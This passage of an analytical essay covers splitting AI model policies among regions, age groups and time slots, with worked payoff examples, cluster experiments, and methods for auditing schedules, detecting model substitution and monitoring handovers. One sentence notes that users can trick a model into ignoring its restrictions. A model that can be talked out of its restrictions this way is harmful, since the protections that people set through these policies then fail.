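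Someone must then decide who in region 1 gets B. Drawing names at random subjects each resident to a lottery. Region 1's government can count on an average very close to three quarters, but a resident who loses the single draw has B permanently. Rotating B among residents avoids this. The designer could divide region 1 into four equal districts and give each of them B for one month in four. A would still serve 60 per cent of all people in any month, and every resident of region 1 would have A for nine months of the year.

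People who can change groups can escape a policy that doesn't suit them, but their moves also change each policy's share. If a tenth of region 1's people in the original example switch to B, A's share falls from 60 per cent to 54. The parties can let A's share be whatever fraction of people choose it, or they can restore the share by moving others into A's group against their will. Free choice seems better when a policy is meant to serve its users, but it doesn't work when the policy is meant to restrain them, because a teenager who could leave the teenagers' version at will would get little protection from it.

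Some rules have to apply to every group. The safety check that each policy passed before the bargain sets a minimum. The parties also need common rules on telling people which policy applies to them and on dealings between the groups. Changing the boundaries, like changing the order of turns, should require every party's consent, because a party that can redraw a region or redefine a user group on its own can take people from the other side, much as the president of the Comoros took years in office from the island whose turn was next.

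### When a split is better than the lottery

Suppose region 1 has 60 per cent of the people and runs A, while region 2 has 40 per cent and runs B. Each party cares mostly about its own region, but a fraction s of its concern is for the other, where it may have relatives, customers or principles at stake. Party 1 gets the full value of A for its own region and nothing for region 2, so the split is worth 10(1 − s) to it. The same formula applies to party 2, with its own s.

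| s | Payoff from the split | Party 1's gain over the lottery's 6 | Party 2's gain over the lottery's 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | −4 | −2 |

Party 1 does better under the split than under the lottery when its s is below 0.4, and party 2 does better when its s is below 0.6. These thresholds are the shares of concern each party would place in the other region if it cared equally about every person, because 40 per cent of the people live in region 2 and 60 per cent in region 1. At those values the split gives the same (6, 4) as the lottery. A party loses from the split only if it cares more, person for person, about the other region than about its own. A government rarely will, but a human rights organization or a church with most of its members abroad could.

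If s is 0.2 for both parties, the split gives (8, 8). Like the hypothetical policy C described at the start, it lies beyond the line between A and B, and the Nash rule would select it without any mixing.

A party whose s is above its threshold can still accept a modified split. Suppose party 1's s is 0.45 and party 2's is 0.2, so that the split gives (5.5, 8) and party 1 would rather have the lottery. If the parties run the split for eight months out of ten and A in both regions for the other two, each averages 6.4, which is more than the lottery gives either of them. Letting a fifth of region 2's people have A all the time, most obviously those who already prefer it, gives the same averages. An arrangement like this is available whenever the two values of s add up to less than 1.

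The designer can estimate s by offering a party a choice between the split and a lottery. If party 1 is indifferent between the split and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of A everywhere, its s is 0.2. Parties have some reason to overstate s, because a party that claims to suffer from events across the border can ask for compensation.

A party that doesn't care about outsiders can still lose from a split because of spillovers, which are effects of one group's policy on people in another group. For example, if a fifth of the AI-written material that people in region 1 read comes from region 2's system, party 1 may lose about a fifth of A's value, the same as if its s were 0.2.

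The formula assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of people under the other policy, but for some behavior they don't. One permissive region may be enough to supply the whole world with forged images. Party 1 would then do almost as badly as if B ran everywhere, which gives it nothing, even though B covers only 40 per cent of people. The lottery would have given it a 60 per cent chance of avoiding the problem. The parties should therefore apply the threshold to each kind of behavior separately. Each region can decide how a system teaches algebra, since that hardly affects the other region, but the common rules should cover whether it writes malware, since that affects everyone.

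### Splits in use in late 2026

Companies already run different policies for different groups of people. These splits came from law, markets and the companies' own choices, not from a bargain that promised any party a share of the users.

OpenAI's rules are the easiest to examine because the company publishes them. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. No user or developer can override the root rules at the top. At the next level, OpenAI can vary the rules by product or by a user characteristic such as age. Certain "red-line" principles apply to every deployment, including a ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out mass surveillance. For consumer products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI says localization should not override anything above the lowest level of authority, except to comply with the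 law.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) applies these rules to countries that want their own version. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer is supposed to indicate what type of information was removed and why. Developers who build on OpenAI's models and organizations that subscribe to ChatGPT don't have to follow the extra consumer principles, though OpenAI encourages them to. A government that commissions its own version may therefore get more latitude than one that asks ChatGPT to obey local law.

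Staff from several departments approve changes to the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anyone in the company can comment, and the public can give feedback. Countries and user groups can complain or lobby, but they have no vote. OpenAI also acknowledges in the article that its models don't yet fully behave as the spec describes.

Estonia is the clearest example of a national version. In February 2026 OpenAI was piloting a ChatGPT for Estonian students that draws on local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI has since described a nationwide deployment led by the country's Ministry of Education through the AI Leap Foundation. *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the program covers nearly 20,000 students in the 10th and 11th grades and that Google is a second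 partner. Officials thought a ban was impractical because students already used chatbots for homework. According to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, Estonian scientists helped develop the product because the programme is meant to have students direct their own learning rather than hand it over to a chatbot. Other countries lose little if Estonian teenagers get a stricter tutor, so s is probably low here.

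Outsiders and dissenters have more at stake in the United Arab Emirates. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to keep the global ChatGPT available in the country, adapt it to Emirati law and tell users when a request ran into a legal restriction. The two versions would divide people partly by institution, with officials using one and the public using the other.

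OpenAI does not appear to have announced a launch of the government version by early November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) lists four agreements the company signed in Abu Dhabi that month, covering work for the oil company ADNOC, a project to make regulations machine-readable, investment analysis, and wider use of AI in government, business and education. Some of this work runs on computers inside the UAE, and OpenAI's regional policy lead emphasized local processing when he discussed AI sovereignty in Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says*. Running a model on local computers gives a country more control over its data, but the model may behave exactly as it does elsewhere.

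Users can also be split by age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put teen safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals. The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous activities and disordered eating. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

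OpenAI assigns the teen version to anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 and anyone its software estimates to be under 18. Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يتنبأ «ChatGPT» بعمر المستخدم ويُفعّل تجربة المراهقين؟*, an Arabic-language guide to the system, lists the signals the software uses, including general topics of conversation, hours of use and the age of the account. When OpenAI is unsure, it defaults to the teen version. An adult placed there by mistake can switch by sending a live photo of their face, an identity document or both to an outside company, Persona. Defaulting to the teen version is reasonable if the adult version harms teenagers more than the teen version harms adults, but some adults have to give up privacy to get the policy meant for them.

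It is unclear how well the split works. A researcher at the think tank RAND pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026) that OpenAI's launch materials did not give the proportion of actual teenagers the system identifies. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) described tests that the advocacy group Common Sense Media ran before and after the launch. Some guardrails worked, but no alert reached a parent when testers posing as teenagers talked for up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. Parties that agree to a split therefore still need proof that each person gets the right policy.

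### Harm that crosses the boundary

In January 2026, the social network X tried to restrict an AI system by location. Users had been asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, for sexualized images of real people. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes how several countries demanded internal data, introduced new rules or threatened to suspend the service. X first limited image editing to paying users, which split users by willingness to pay. According to TechSpot, the limit stopped free users only in public replies to Grok, and they could still edit images on the desktop site and in the app.

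On 14 January X announced two more measures, one meant for all users and one that varied by jurisdiction. The first barred editing photos of real people into revealing clothing. X's statement, which DW quotes, applied this bar to all users and made no exception for countries that allow such editing. The second blocked generating new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only where the law forbids it. TechSpot names the United Kingdom as one such place. News reports didn't always distinguish the two measures. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026), for example, describes the bar on editing as applying "in places where that is illegal".

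The product also did not yet match the announcement. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images with Grok. The Law Society of Ireland's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026) reported that the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre called the restrictions "not enough".

Even a geographic block that worked perfectly would have been a poor fit for this harm, because it depends on where the user is, and the person harmed is the one in the picture. A user in a country that permits such images can make one of a woman in London and post it where her colleagues will see it, so British law protects her only from people in Britain. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, a worldwide rule is better.

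Users can also appear to be in another country by using a virtual private network, and a check based on internet addresses then puts them in the wrong group. A check based on identity documents is harder to fool but requires everyone to hand over more data. Albergotti mentions that users can also get around a national version by tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions or by running an open-source model on their own machine. A party that wants a very strict policy should expect some of its people to leave the system altogether, which makes the policy less valuable to that party.

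AI agents raise a separate problem, because they deal with people and other agents in both regions. Suppose an agent in region 1 negotiates a delivery with a firm in region 2, and region 2's policy, B, is the stricter. Letting the stricter policy govern every cross-border deal, which might seem safest, would change the shares that the parties agreed on. If people dealt with one another without regard to borders, 36 per cent of deals would be within region 1, 16 per cent within region 2 and 48 per cent between them. B would then govern 64 per cent of all deals instead of the agreed 40. If only 10 per cent of deals crossed the border, B's share would still rise to 45 per cent.

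The parties can treat cross-border deals as a third group with its own 60–40 split and use the timetable algorithm's running count to decide which policy applies to the next deal. If a deal could seriously harm someone, the stricter policy should apply regardless of the count, and the parties should allow for this when they set the shares.

### Measuring interference with cluster experiments

The parties can measure spillovers before they commit to a split. An ordinary trial assigns each person to A or B at random and compares the averages. This works only if one person's result doesn't depend on which policy other people have. When it does, which statisticians call interference, the trial gives the wrong answer. For example, if B's users send misleading messages to A's users, A looks worse than it would if everyone had A.

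A cluster experiment assigns policy A or B to whole groups of people who mostly deal with one another, such as towns or schools. Most of a person's contacts then have the same policy as that person, so comparing clusters comes closer to showing what would happen if everyone had A or everyone had B. To measure the interference itself, researchers randomly choose what proportion of people in each town will get B, then randomly choose which people get it. In the invented result below, scores measure how well the system serves each person by party 1's standards.

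| Type of town | Average score of A's users | Average score of B's users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has A | 10 | – |
| Half have A and half have B | 8.5 | 1 |
| Everyone has B | – | 0 |

A's users lose 1.5 points to spillover when half of their neighbors have B, and B's users gain 1 point from having neighbors with A. Researchers who looked only at the mixed towns would conclude that A is 7.5 points better than B, although moving a whole town from B to A raises the average by 10 points.

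The experiment should include towns where different proportions of people have B, such as 10, 25 and 50 per cent. If A's users already lose 1.5 points where only 10 per cent of people have B, the harm isn't proportional to B's share, and giving B a smaller region would hardly limit it. The parties would then need a common rule for whichever behavior causes the loss.

Cluster experiments need many clusters, because people in the same town tend to have similar results, so each extra person there adds little information. The standard correction divides the number of people by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of people per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the results of two people in the same cluster. With 40 towns of 1,000 people each and a correlation of only 0.01, the 40,000 participants provide about as much information as 3,600 independent ones. Comparing region 1 with region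 2 after the split gives far weaker evidence, because with only two clusters, any difference in results could come from the policies or from anything else that differs between the regions.

Even when groups are whole towns, residents have contacts elsewhere, so effects can spread between groups. Researchers can reduce this spillover by choosing groups with few outside ties, and can check for it by comparing people near a boundary with people far from one.

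A phased rollout is an easy opportunity for such an experiment. OpenAI says, for example, that high-school students in its education program first get access through small pilots. It is also working with the University of Tartu and Stanford on a long-term study of 20,000 students. If a public draw decides which schools start first, the schools still waiting serve as the comparison group.

An experiment measures the effects that cross the boundary, but not how much party 1 minds what happens to people in region 2, so the parties still have to find out that part of s by asking. A trial that lasts a few months will also miss effects that take years to appear, such as a gradual loss of shared knowledge between regions.

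### The case for polycentric norms

The splits discussed so far settle disputes between parties who would each prefer their own policy everywhere. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think different norms for different communities are desirable in themselves. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names.

Leibo and colleagues criticize what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on one ethics. Someone who accepts this can treat disagreements about AI behavior as mistakes to be cleared up. Leibo and colleagues consider the axiom optional and doubtful, because many disagreements survive education and debate. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise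 hold the patches together. People can live under such institutions without sharing values, as members of opposing parties do when they follow the rules of the same legislature.

They make two practical arguments against a single policy for everyone. The first is that such a policy tends to be bland, because a system that can't tell which setting it is in has to suit the least forgiving one. A joke that would be fine from a comedy-writing assistant would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant, so a shared policy would make the comedy assistant worse without helping anyone else. A more capable model would have the same problem, because it would still have to fit every context at once.

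The other argument is political. A company that imposes one set of values on everyone has to treat dissenting views as errors, and Leibo and colleagues fear this will provoke resistance and weaken trust in institutions. They also think the main danger of powerful AI is that one actor, human or artificial, gains overwhelming power, which is harder when there are many centers of authority.

The proposal has four parts. Systems should know more about the context in which they operate, communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, and those norms should change with feedback. Finally, authority should be *polycentric*, meaning that users, developers, platforms and regulators each decide some questions, with overlapping responsibilities. The underlying model's provider would maintain basic safety guardrails, and others would adapt the model from there. OpenAI's arrangement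 of root rules with local variation is similar, although one company controls most of the levels.

Leibo and colleagues anticipate the charge of relativism. They reply that norms may vary, but some ways of managing conflict work better than others, and people can study them rigorously. They also expect communities to make claims on one another. Environmental groups seek laws that bind everyone, and social media platforms apply their rules to billions of users. Leibo and colleagues think a stable society has to manage such claims across boundaries and can't simply reject them.

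The hardest question this leaves open for a designer is who writes the guardrails. Leibo and colleagues argue that attempts to write neutral, minimal principles always import assumptions from some moral tradition. If so, the parties have as much reason to bargain over the common rules as over A and B, and a provider that writes those rules alone settles part of the dispute in advance. Leibo and colleagues' framework supports letting communities differ, but it doesn't specify each party's share or how to divide the people both want to include.

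Another drawback of adapting a system to region, social role and local customs is that the system has to collect personal information. Leibo and colleagues accept this and call for safeguards such as processing data on the user's own device.

### Minorities, common ground and discrimination

A regional split satisfies governments more reliably than it satisfies their residents. If 20 per cent of region 1's residents prefer B and 25 per cent of region 2's residents prefer A, the split gives 78 per cent of everyone the policy they want, compared with an expected 52 per cent under the lottery. But the other 22 per cent don't get theirs for as long as the agreement lasts, whereas the lottery would have given them a chance of getting it and a timetable would have given it to them for part of the time.

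This matters most when the policy concerns the minority itself. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a country prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and someone there who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law. The notice is better than silence because the user learns that an answer exists, but the user still doesn't get the answer. The people most likely to need it are also those whom the government at the bargaining table is least likely to represent.

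Polycentric authority partly answers this objection because it counts individual users among the centers of authority. If residents can opt out of their region's policy, nobody has to lose from the split. But a government that wants B because it restrains dissenters will refuse to allow this, so the parties need common rules on which freedoms no region can remove. They should settle these rules before they draw the boundaries, because afterwards each government has a group of people under its control and less reason to make concessions on their behalf.

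Splits may also leave groups with less common ground. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that models are cultural products as much as technical tools. If assistants in neighboring countries give different accounts of the same war, the countries' citizens will find it harder to negotiate about it, and the next bargain over AI behavior will start from a wider disagreement. A split that looks good at today's value of s in the earlier calculation could therefore leave everyone with worse options later.

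OpenAI's rule that localization can't change the substance or balance of facts directly addresses this worry, but the exception for legal compliance weakens it. Under that rule, a law can't make ChatGPT assert a falsehood, but it can make ChatGPT leave out one side's best evidence. The answer is then unbalanced, even if a notice marks the gap. Parties who share OpenAI's aim could put factual questions under the common rules and let regions vary only in language, teaching methods and manners.

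A split treats people differently because of their group, which would count as discrimination in other settings. This objection is weakest when people choose their group. It is stronger for nationality, which few people can change, and strongest when an operator infers a trait such as religion from someone's conversations and assigns them a policy based on it. A bargain between governments doesn't remove the objection, since the people affected may never have agreed to be part of it.

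Age is an unusual case because everyone who lives long enough belongs to both groups. A 15-year-old gets the stricter policy now and the adult one in three years, so over a lifetime an age-based split works like a schedule in which everyone gets the same turns. A split by region or religion doesn't ensure this. If the parties assign people to a policy they wouldn't choose, they can rotate the assignment, as with the four districts of region 1.

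## Checking that a schedule or split is safe and is being followed

An auditor of a schedule or split needs to check whether the agreed policy ran at the agreed times and for the agreed people, whether the parties got fair shares, and whether the arrangement is safe, including when one policy replaces another. Each needs a separate check because an operator can follow a timetable exactly while one party gets only the unimportant months, and a fair timetable can still fail dangerously at a handover.

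### Auditing a lottery and auditing a schedule

Suppose an operator claims to draw policy A for each decision with a probability of 60 per cent. To estimate the true probability within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs about

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369 draws.

A busy chatbot produces that many in minutes, but parties who draw once a month would need more than 30 years. Even then, the auditor learns only the overall frequency. An operator who picked A in exactly 60 per cent of cases would pass the audit, even if those were the cases that mattered most to party 1.

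The alternative is to prove that each draw was sound, which can't be done by reading the software. An article on accountable algorithms published by LSE explains that computers often take their randomness from things like the time of day and mouse movements. Nobody can reproduce these afterwards, so even someone with the complete source code can't confirm that a computerized lottery chose the right winner.

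The parties therefore need a draw designed to be checked. The blog Educated Guesswork lists what they should publish before the draw: a numbered list of the options, the formula that turns a seed into a number, and a source for the seed that anyone can verify, that nobody can yet predict, and that nobody likely to cheat controls. Future lottery results or the last digits of stock prices would do. *Verifiable Random Selection* (Thomson, 2023), a draft internet standard that has since expired, combines outside sources with a one-time code and uses the result to sort the options into a random order.

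Simpler draws are easier to watch. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, a paper on choosing members of citizens' assemblies, favors drawing one panel from a prepared list with equal chances, because organizers can do this in public view. Parties to an AI bargain could draw one of ten numbered balls, six for A and four for B. They shouldn't ask the AI system to choose, because language models are known to give biased answers when asked for random numbers or coin flips, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes.

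A published schedule can be checked without such machinery. P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms* quotes the computer scientist Edward Felten as saying that if a procedure is public and deterministic, and its inputs are known, anyone can run it and compare the results. If the schedule assigns month 4 to policy B but policy A runs instead, that month alone is a breach, and no statistics are needed to show it.

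An operator might cheat for only part of a slot, so the auditor should check at random moments. If the wrong policy runs 10 per cent of the time, an auditor who makes 29 independent checks has a 95 per cent chance of catching it. This assumes each check correctly identifies the policy in force.

### The clock, the labels and the record

A schedule is easy to audit only if the auditor can trust the information about when each policy ran and for whom. The agreement should name an outside time source so that an operator cannot lengthen a favored slot by adjusting the system's clock. It should also name a time zone, because a slot that ends at midnight ends at different moments in different regions.

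In a population split, total counts can hide people placed in the wrong group. Suppose A should serve the 60 per cent of people in region 1, and the system puts 5 per cent of each region's people in the wrong group. A then serves 59 per cent of everyone, which looks nearly perfect, although one person in twenty has the wrong policy. To catch such errors, the auditor should pick people at random, establish which policy each should have, and compare it with the one they do have. If 59 people in a row have the right policy, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent.

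These checks could expose private details, such as someone's age. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* describes a similar problem at airports, where officials might search everyone on a secret list and a random 5 per cent of other travelers. Cryptography can let a traveler confirm that the selection was correct without learning whether they were on the list or picked at random. A system that assigns policies by age or region could in principle offer its users a similar proof.

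The record of which policy ran is the hardest of the three to secure, because an operator who controls a log can usually rewrite it. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* proposes combining two cryptographic tools to prevent this. A commitment fixes a hidden value that the operator can reveal later but can't change. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Together they let the public verify from the log, for example, that the operator made all its decisions under the same policy.

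For a schedule, the agreement could list a digital fingerprint of each policy, covering the model, its instructions and its settings. The log would record the fingerprint of whatever ran. Any update changes the fingerprint, so the parties need a procedure for approving updates.

### Identifying a policy from its behavior

An outside auditor may have no access to the operator's computers and have to judge from the system's answers. The operator could substitute a different model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama, a family of open models, differed from the reference version. But that audit compared text, which also changes when a provider adds its own instructions, known as a system prompt. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to genuine models, the same test wrongly reported a substitution 67 per cent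 of the time, and another text-based test did so 53 per cent of the time.

Their own test looks at which action a model takes when several tools do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. The auditor runs each of 20 such tasks 50 times on the suspect service and on a reference copy, then measures the distance between the two patterns of choices. To check whether that distance could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the labels "suspect" and "reference" within each task 1,000 times, measuring the distance again each time. The test told apart all 630 pairs of different models and raised false alarms in 7 per cent of the cases with added system prompts.

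If a schedule's policies A and B are the same model with different instructions, a test that largely ignores instructions could miss a switch between them. A text-based test might detect the switch, but it needs the right reference for comparison. *CertClaim* (2026) criticizes existing methods for comparing a service with the claimed model in a single configuration, which makes an honest provider's change of settings look like fraud. The auditor should therefore keep a reference copy of each policy exactly as the parties approved it.

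An auditor who has both copies can choose questions that they tend to answer differently. Suppose A answers "yes" to such questions 90 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent of the time. If the auditor asks ten and concludes that A is running when at least six answers are "yes", the auditor will be wrong about 0.2 per cent of the time when A is running and 0.6 per cent of the time when B is. The questions must look like ordinary requests, or the operator could recognize them and answer them with the scheduled policy.

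Two other methods rely less on ordinary answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many checks need internal access or an honest provider. It proposes that a trusted auditor hold secret verification material and examine only the reasoning summaries that users can see. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what software it is running, does not use the model's answers at all. It requires the operator's cooperation, so the parties should demand attestation before they sign an agreement.

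### Checking the shares

When the shares are fixed, the auditor can check lag in one pass through the log. Ten years of daily slots make about 3,650 entries, few enough to check easily in a spreadsheet.

When preferences change from round to round, there may be no fixed share to check against. Testing the representation conditions for quota schemes means checking whether any group of voters got less than it was owed, and 50 voters can form more than a quadrillion groups.

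Elkind and colleagues show that a general shortcut is unlikely. They prove that the check is coNP-complete even with three options and under weak justified representation, which protects only groups that agree in every round. This means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone names the group, but no known method can rule out violations in reasonable time in every large case.

The proof uses the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains a given number of people who all know one another. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for solving it. Elkind and colleagues turn any such network into an election, so a fast way to check the election would also be a fast way to find cliques.

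In an example with four people, the first three all know one another, and the fourth knows only the third. Each person becomes a voter with their own round. Voters approve only option y in their own round, both x and y in the round of someone they know, and only x in a stranger's round.

| Round | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | x, y | x, y | x |
| 2 | x, y | y | x, y | x |
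| 3 | x, y | x, y | y | x, y |
| 4 | x | x | x, y | y |

A group of these voters agrees in every round if and only if all its members know one another. In a member's own round, that member approves only y, which any voter who doesn't know that member would reject. In a round that belongs to someone outside the group, all the members approve x.

To look for three mutual acquaintances, we add eight voters who approve only a third option, z, and let z win all four rounds. There are now twelve voters. Any three who agree in all four rounds have a demand of 4 × 3/12 = 1, so at least one of them should approve a winner at least once. None of the original four voters does. Smaller groups have a demand below 1, which rounds down to zero, so the outcome fails exactly when three of the original four all know one another, as voters 1, 2 and 3 do. The same method works for a network of any size.

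This is a bigger problem for an auditor who has to certify that nobody was wronged than for a group that thinks it was. Voters 1, 2 and 3 can prove they were wronged with simple arithmetic. Parties that can't do a full check could publish the ballots and winners and let groups bring complaints, although a neglected group whose members don't know about one another may never complain.

### Cases that are easy to check

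Most bargains over AI behavior involve only a few parties, so the auditor can usually check every group. Ten voters form 1,023 groups, and 20 form about a million. Checking is also easier when there are few rounds. Elkind and colleagues go through every sequence of options and every set of rounds, list the voters who approve that sequence throughout those rounds, and start with the least satisfied. With three options, this means trying 46,656 combinations for six rounds and more than two billion for twelve.

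With two options, checking weak justified representation only requires counting the voters who approve only the losing option in every round. Any group with a complaint must consist of these voters, and they always agree with one another. Checking is also easy when voters never withdraw an approval. This could happen if developers only add policies to the list and nobody's opinion of the existing ones changes.

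Rankings complicate the check because the auditor doesn't know where in the ranking each voter's approval stops. In September 2026, Hazon and colleagues worked out how the difficulty of the check depends on the ways this cutoff may vary. The table gives their results for weak justified representation. "On a line" means that voters and options have positions on a scale, such as from permissive to strict, and voters prefer options closer to them.

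| Where approval may stop | Any rankings | Three options on a line |
|---|---|---|
| At the same rank for all voters and rounds | Easy up to three options, hard from four | Easy |
| At the same rank for all voters, but a different one each round | Easy up to two options, hard from three | Hard |
| At a different rank for each voter and round | Easy up to two options, hard from three | Easy |

The condition in each row is stricter than the one above it, but on a line the strictest is easier to check than the middle one. When every voter may have a different cutoff, a winner fails to represent a group only if all its members prefer the same alternative to the winner. On a line, that happens when all their favorites are on the same side of the winner. The auditor can sort voters into classes by which side their favorite was on in each round, then count the voters in the largest class whose favorite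 never won.

A fair outcome can also be easier to produce than to check. Hazon and colleagues describe a rule that gives voters equal budgets adding up to one unit per round. In each round, the option whose first-choice supporters have the most budget left wins, and those supporters together use up one unit, or all they have left if that is less. If voters never have more than three different first choices in a round, the result meets the strictest version of the proportional condition. Yet checking an arbitrary outcome against that condition is coNP-complete even with two first choices. An auditor who knows that the operator used this rule can rerun it instead of checking the condition directly.

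A variant that releases the budget round by round protects groups over every stretch of the agreement, not just those that begin on the start date. With two first choices per round, no group falls short over any stretch. With three, a group falls at most one round short. This would help a new minister who wants to count from the day they take office.

The parties can also choose a condition that is easy to check, such as EJR+, the condition from Phillips and colleagues that gives credit for partial agreement. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) proposes a stronger one, FJR+, which implies both EJR+ and full justified representation. An outcome that meets FJR+ always exists, and a computer can find one in a reasonable time.

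To check FJR+, the auditor takes each possible number of good rounds, β, and does the following.

1. Collect all the voters who had fewer than β good rounds.
2. For each round, find the largest number of them who approve the same option.
3. Add these numbers over all the rounds and compare the sum with β times the total number of voters.

A larger sum is a violation. If the two are equal, there is a violation when the collected voters are the whole electorate or when the nonzero numbers from step 2 are all the same. Checking this one group for each β is enough, because adding voters can't reduce the numbers in step 2. With 1,000 voters, three options and 120 rounds, the check takes on the order of 400,000 basic steps.

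In the earlier example with four regions and six months, suppose option b wins every month. Region 2 is then the only region with fewer than one good month. It approves something every month, so the sum is 6, which is above the threshold of 1 × 4. The check therefore fails, and region 2 is owed a good month. With the sequence a b b b b b, region 2 has one good month. For β = 2 the sum is 6 and the threshold is 8, so the check passes, as it does for the other values of β. Region 2 therefore has no claim to a second month under FJR+, so the agreement still needs its own minimum for each party.

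If every voter belongs to a fixed party that always wants the same option, FJR+ requires only that each party win at least its share, rounded down. Any timetable from the earliest-deadline algorithm meets this requirement. For parties that assign values to options instead of approving them, *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) gives fast checks for versions of EJR+, but for committee elections, not for a series of decisions.

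### Counting the handovers

Verifying each policy separately leaves the switches between them unchecked. A switch from A to B can fail in different ways from a switch from B to A, so k policies have k(k − 1) possible switches, which is 20 for five policies. If four regions use the system differently, and a switch can happen in six kinds of situation, from a quiet night to an epidemic, five policies produce 20 × 4 × 6 = 480 cases.

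A fixed timetable has a safety advantage over repeated draws because it reduces the number of different kinds of handover. The timetable P Q P R P Q never switches directly between Q and R, so it has four kinds of handover, while a fresh draw in every slot can produce all six. A simple rotation of five policies has only five. The parties can also restrict handovers to quiet nights with no urgent case open.

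If the order has to stay flexible, every handover can go through a simple neutral policy that does nothing risky. Five policies then have ten kinds of handover to check, five into the neutral policy and five out of it. However, the system spends some time running a policy that none of the parties wanted.

Population splits have no handovers if the groups never change, but the auditor has to check how policies behave side by side. Four regions that choose freely among five policies can produce 5⁴ = 625 combinations. If they all follow the same five-policy rotation with fixed starting points, only five combinations occur.

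The risk of a rare failure also grows with the number of handovers. Suppose each handover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. The order A B A B A, repeated with monthly slots, has 96 handovers in ten years, so the chance of serious harm at least once is about 9 per cent. Two-month slots halve the number of handovers and reduce the chance to about 5 per cent.

### Making the schedule part of the specification

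A safety specification that covers only A and B describes two unchanging systems and omits the switches between them. To include the switches, the designer can treat the whole schedule as one policy and add the slot number and the time since the last handover to the description of each situation. Winterer and colleagues similarly build memory into the description of a situation. With 1,000 situations and a ten-month timetable, the verifier then has 10,000 combinations of situation and month to consider, or more if the description also includes the time since the last handover.

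Winterer and colleagues prefer deterministic policies partly because they are small and easy to analyze. Their method can produce a policy that provably meets several requirements at once. For example, it could require their space shuttle to make as many deliveries as possible while spending only a limited number of steps in empty space. They write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. A designer could use it to require that B never take over while a case is open, that staffing stay above a minimum throughout each handover, and that the new policy be running within an hour.

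The proof still depends on a model of the world, so the parties also need to watch what the system does. A runtime monitor is a separate program that compares the system's behavior with the specification while the system runs. It works best for rules that a single observable event can break.

| Rule | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|
| Policy B runs in month 4 | Compare the running policy's fingerprint with the timetable |
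| No handover happens while a case is open | Block the handover until the case closes |
| Every policy runs for at least three weeks | Refuse an earlier switch |
| Every party eventually gets a turn | Nothing, because the turn could always come later |
| Policy B doesn't harm people in region 1 | Raise an alarm, but only if someone measures the harm |

The fourth rule becomes enforceable if the parties replace "eventually" with a date. For the last rule, they have to decide in advance what to measure, and some harms will appear only after the slot has ended.

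An alarm is of little use unless the system has a safe policy to fall back on, and the neutral policy used for handovers could be that fallback. The parties should make sure that nobody gains by setting off alarms during another party's slot, for example by treating an interrupted slot like one cut short by an outage. Someone other than the party whose policy is in force should control the monitor.

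### Minimum slot lengths

Control theorists study similar problems in switched systems, which change from one fixed rule to another. Even if each rule alone would return the system to normal after a disturbance, switching rapidly between them can push it further and further away. One standard remedy is a minimum dwell time, the shortest period a rule must run before the next switch.

Suppose a hospital has a backlog of cases that shrinks at rate λ under either policy, so that after time τ it is e^(−λτ) times its original size. Each handover causes confusion that multiplies the backlog by at most μ. From one handover to the next, the backlog changes by a factor of at most μe^(−λτ), which is below 1 when

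τ > (ln μ)/λ.

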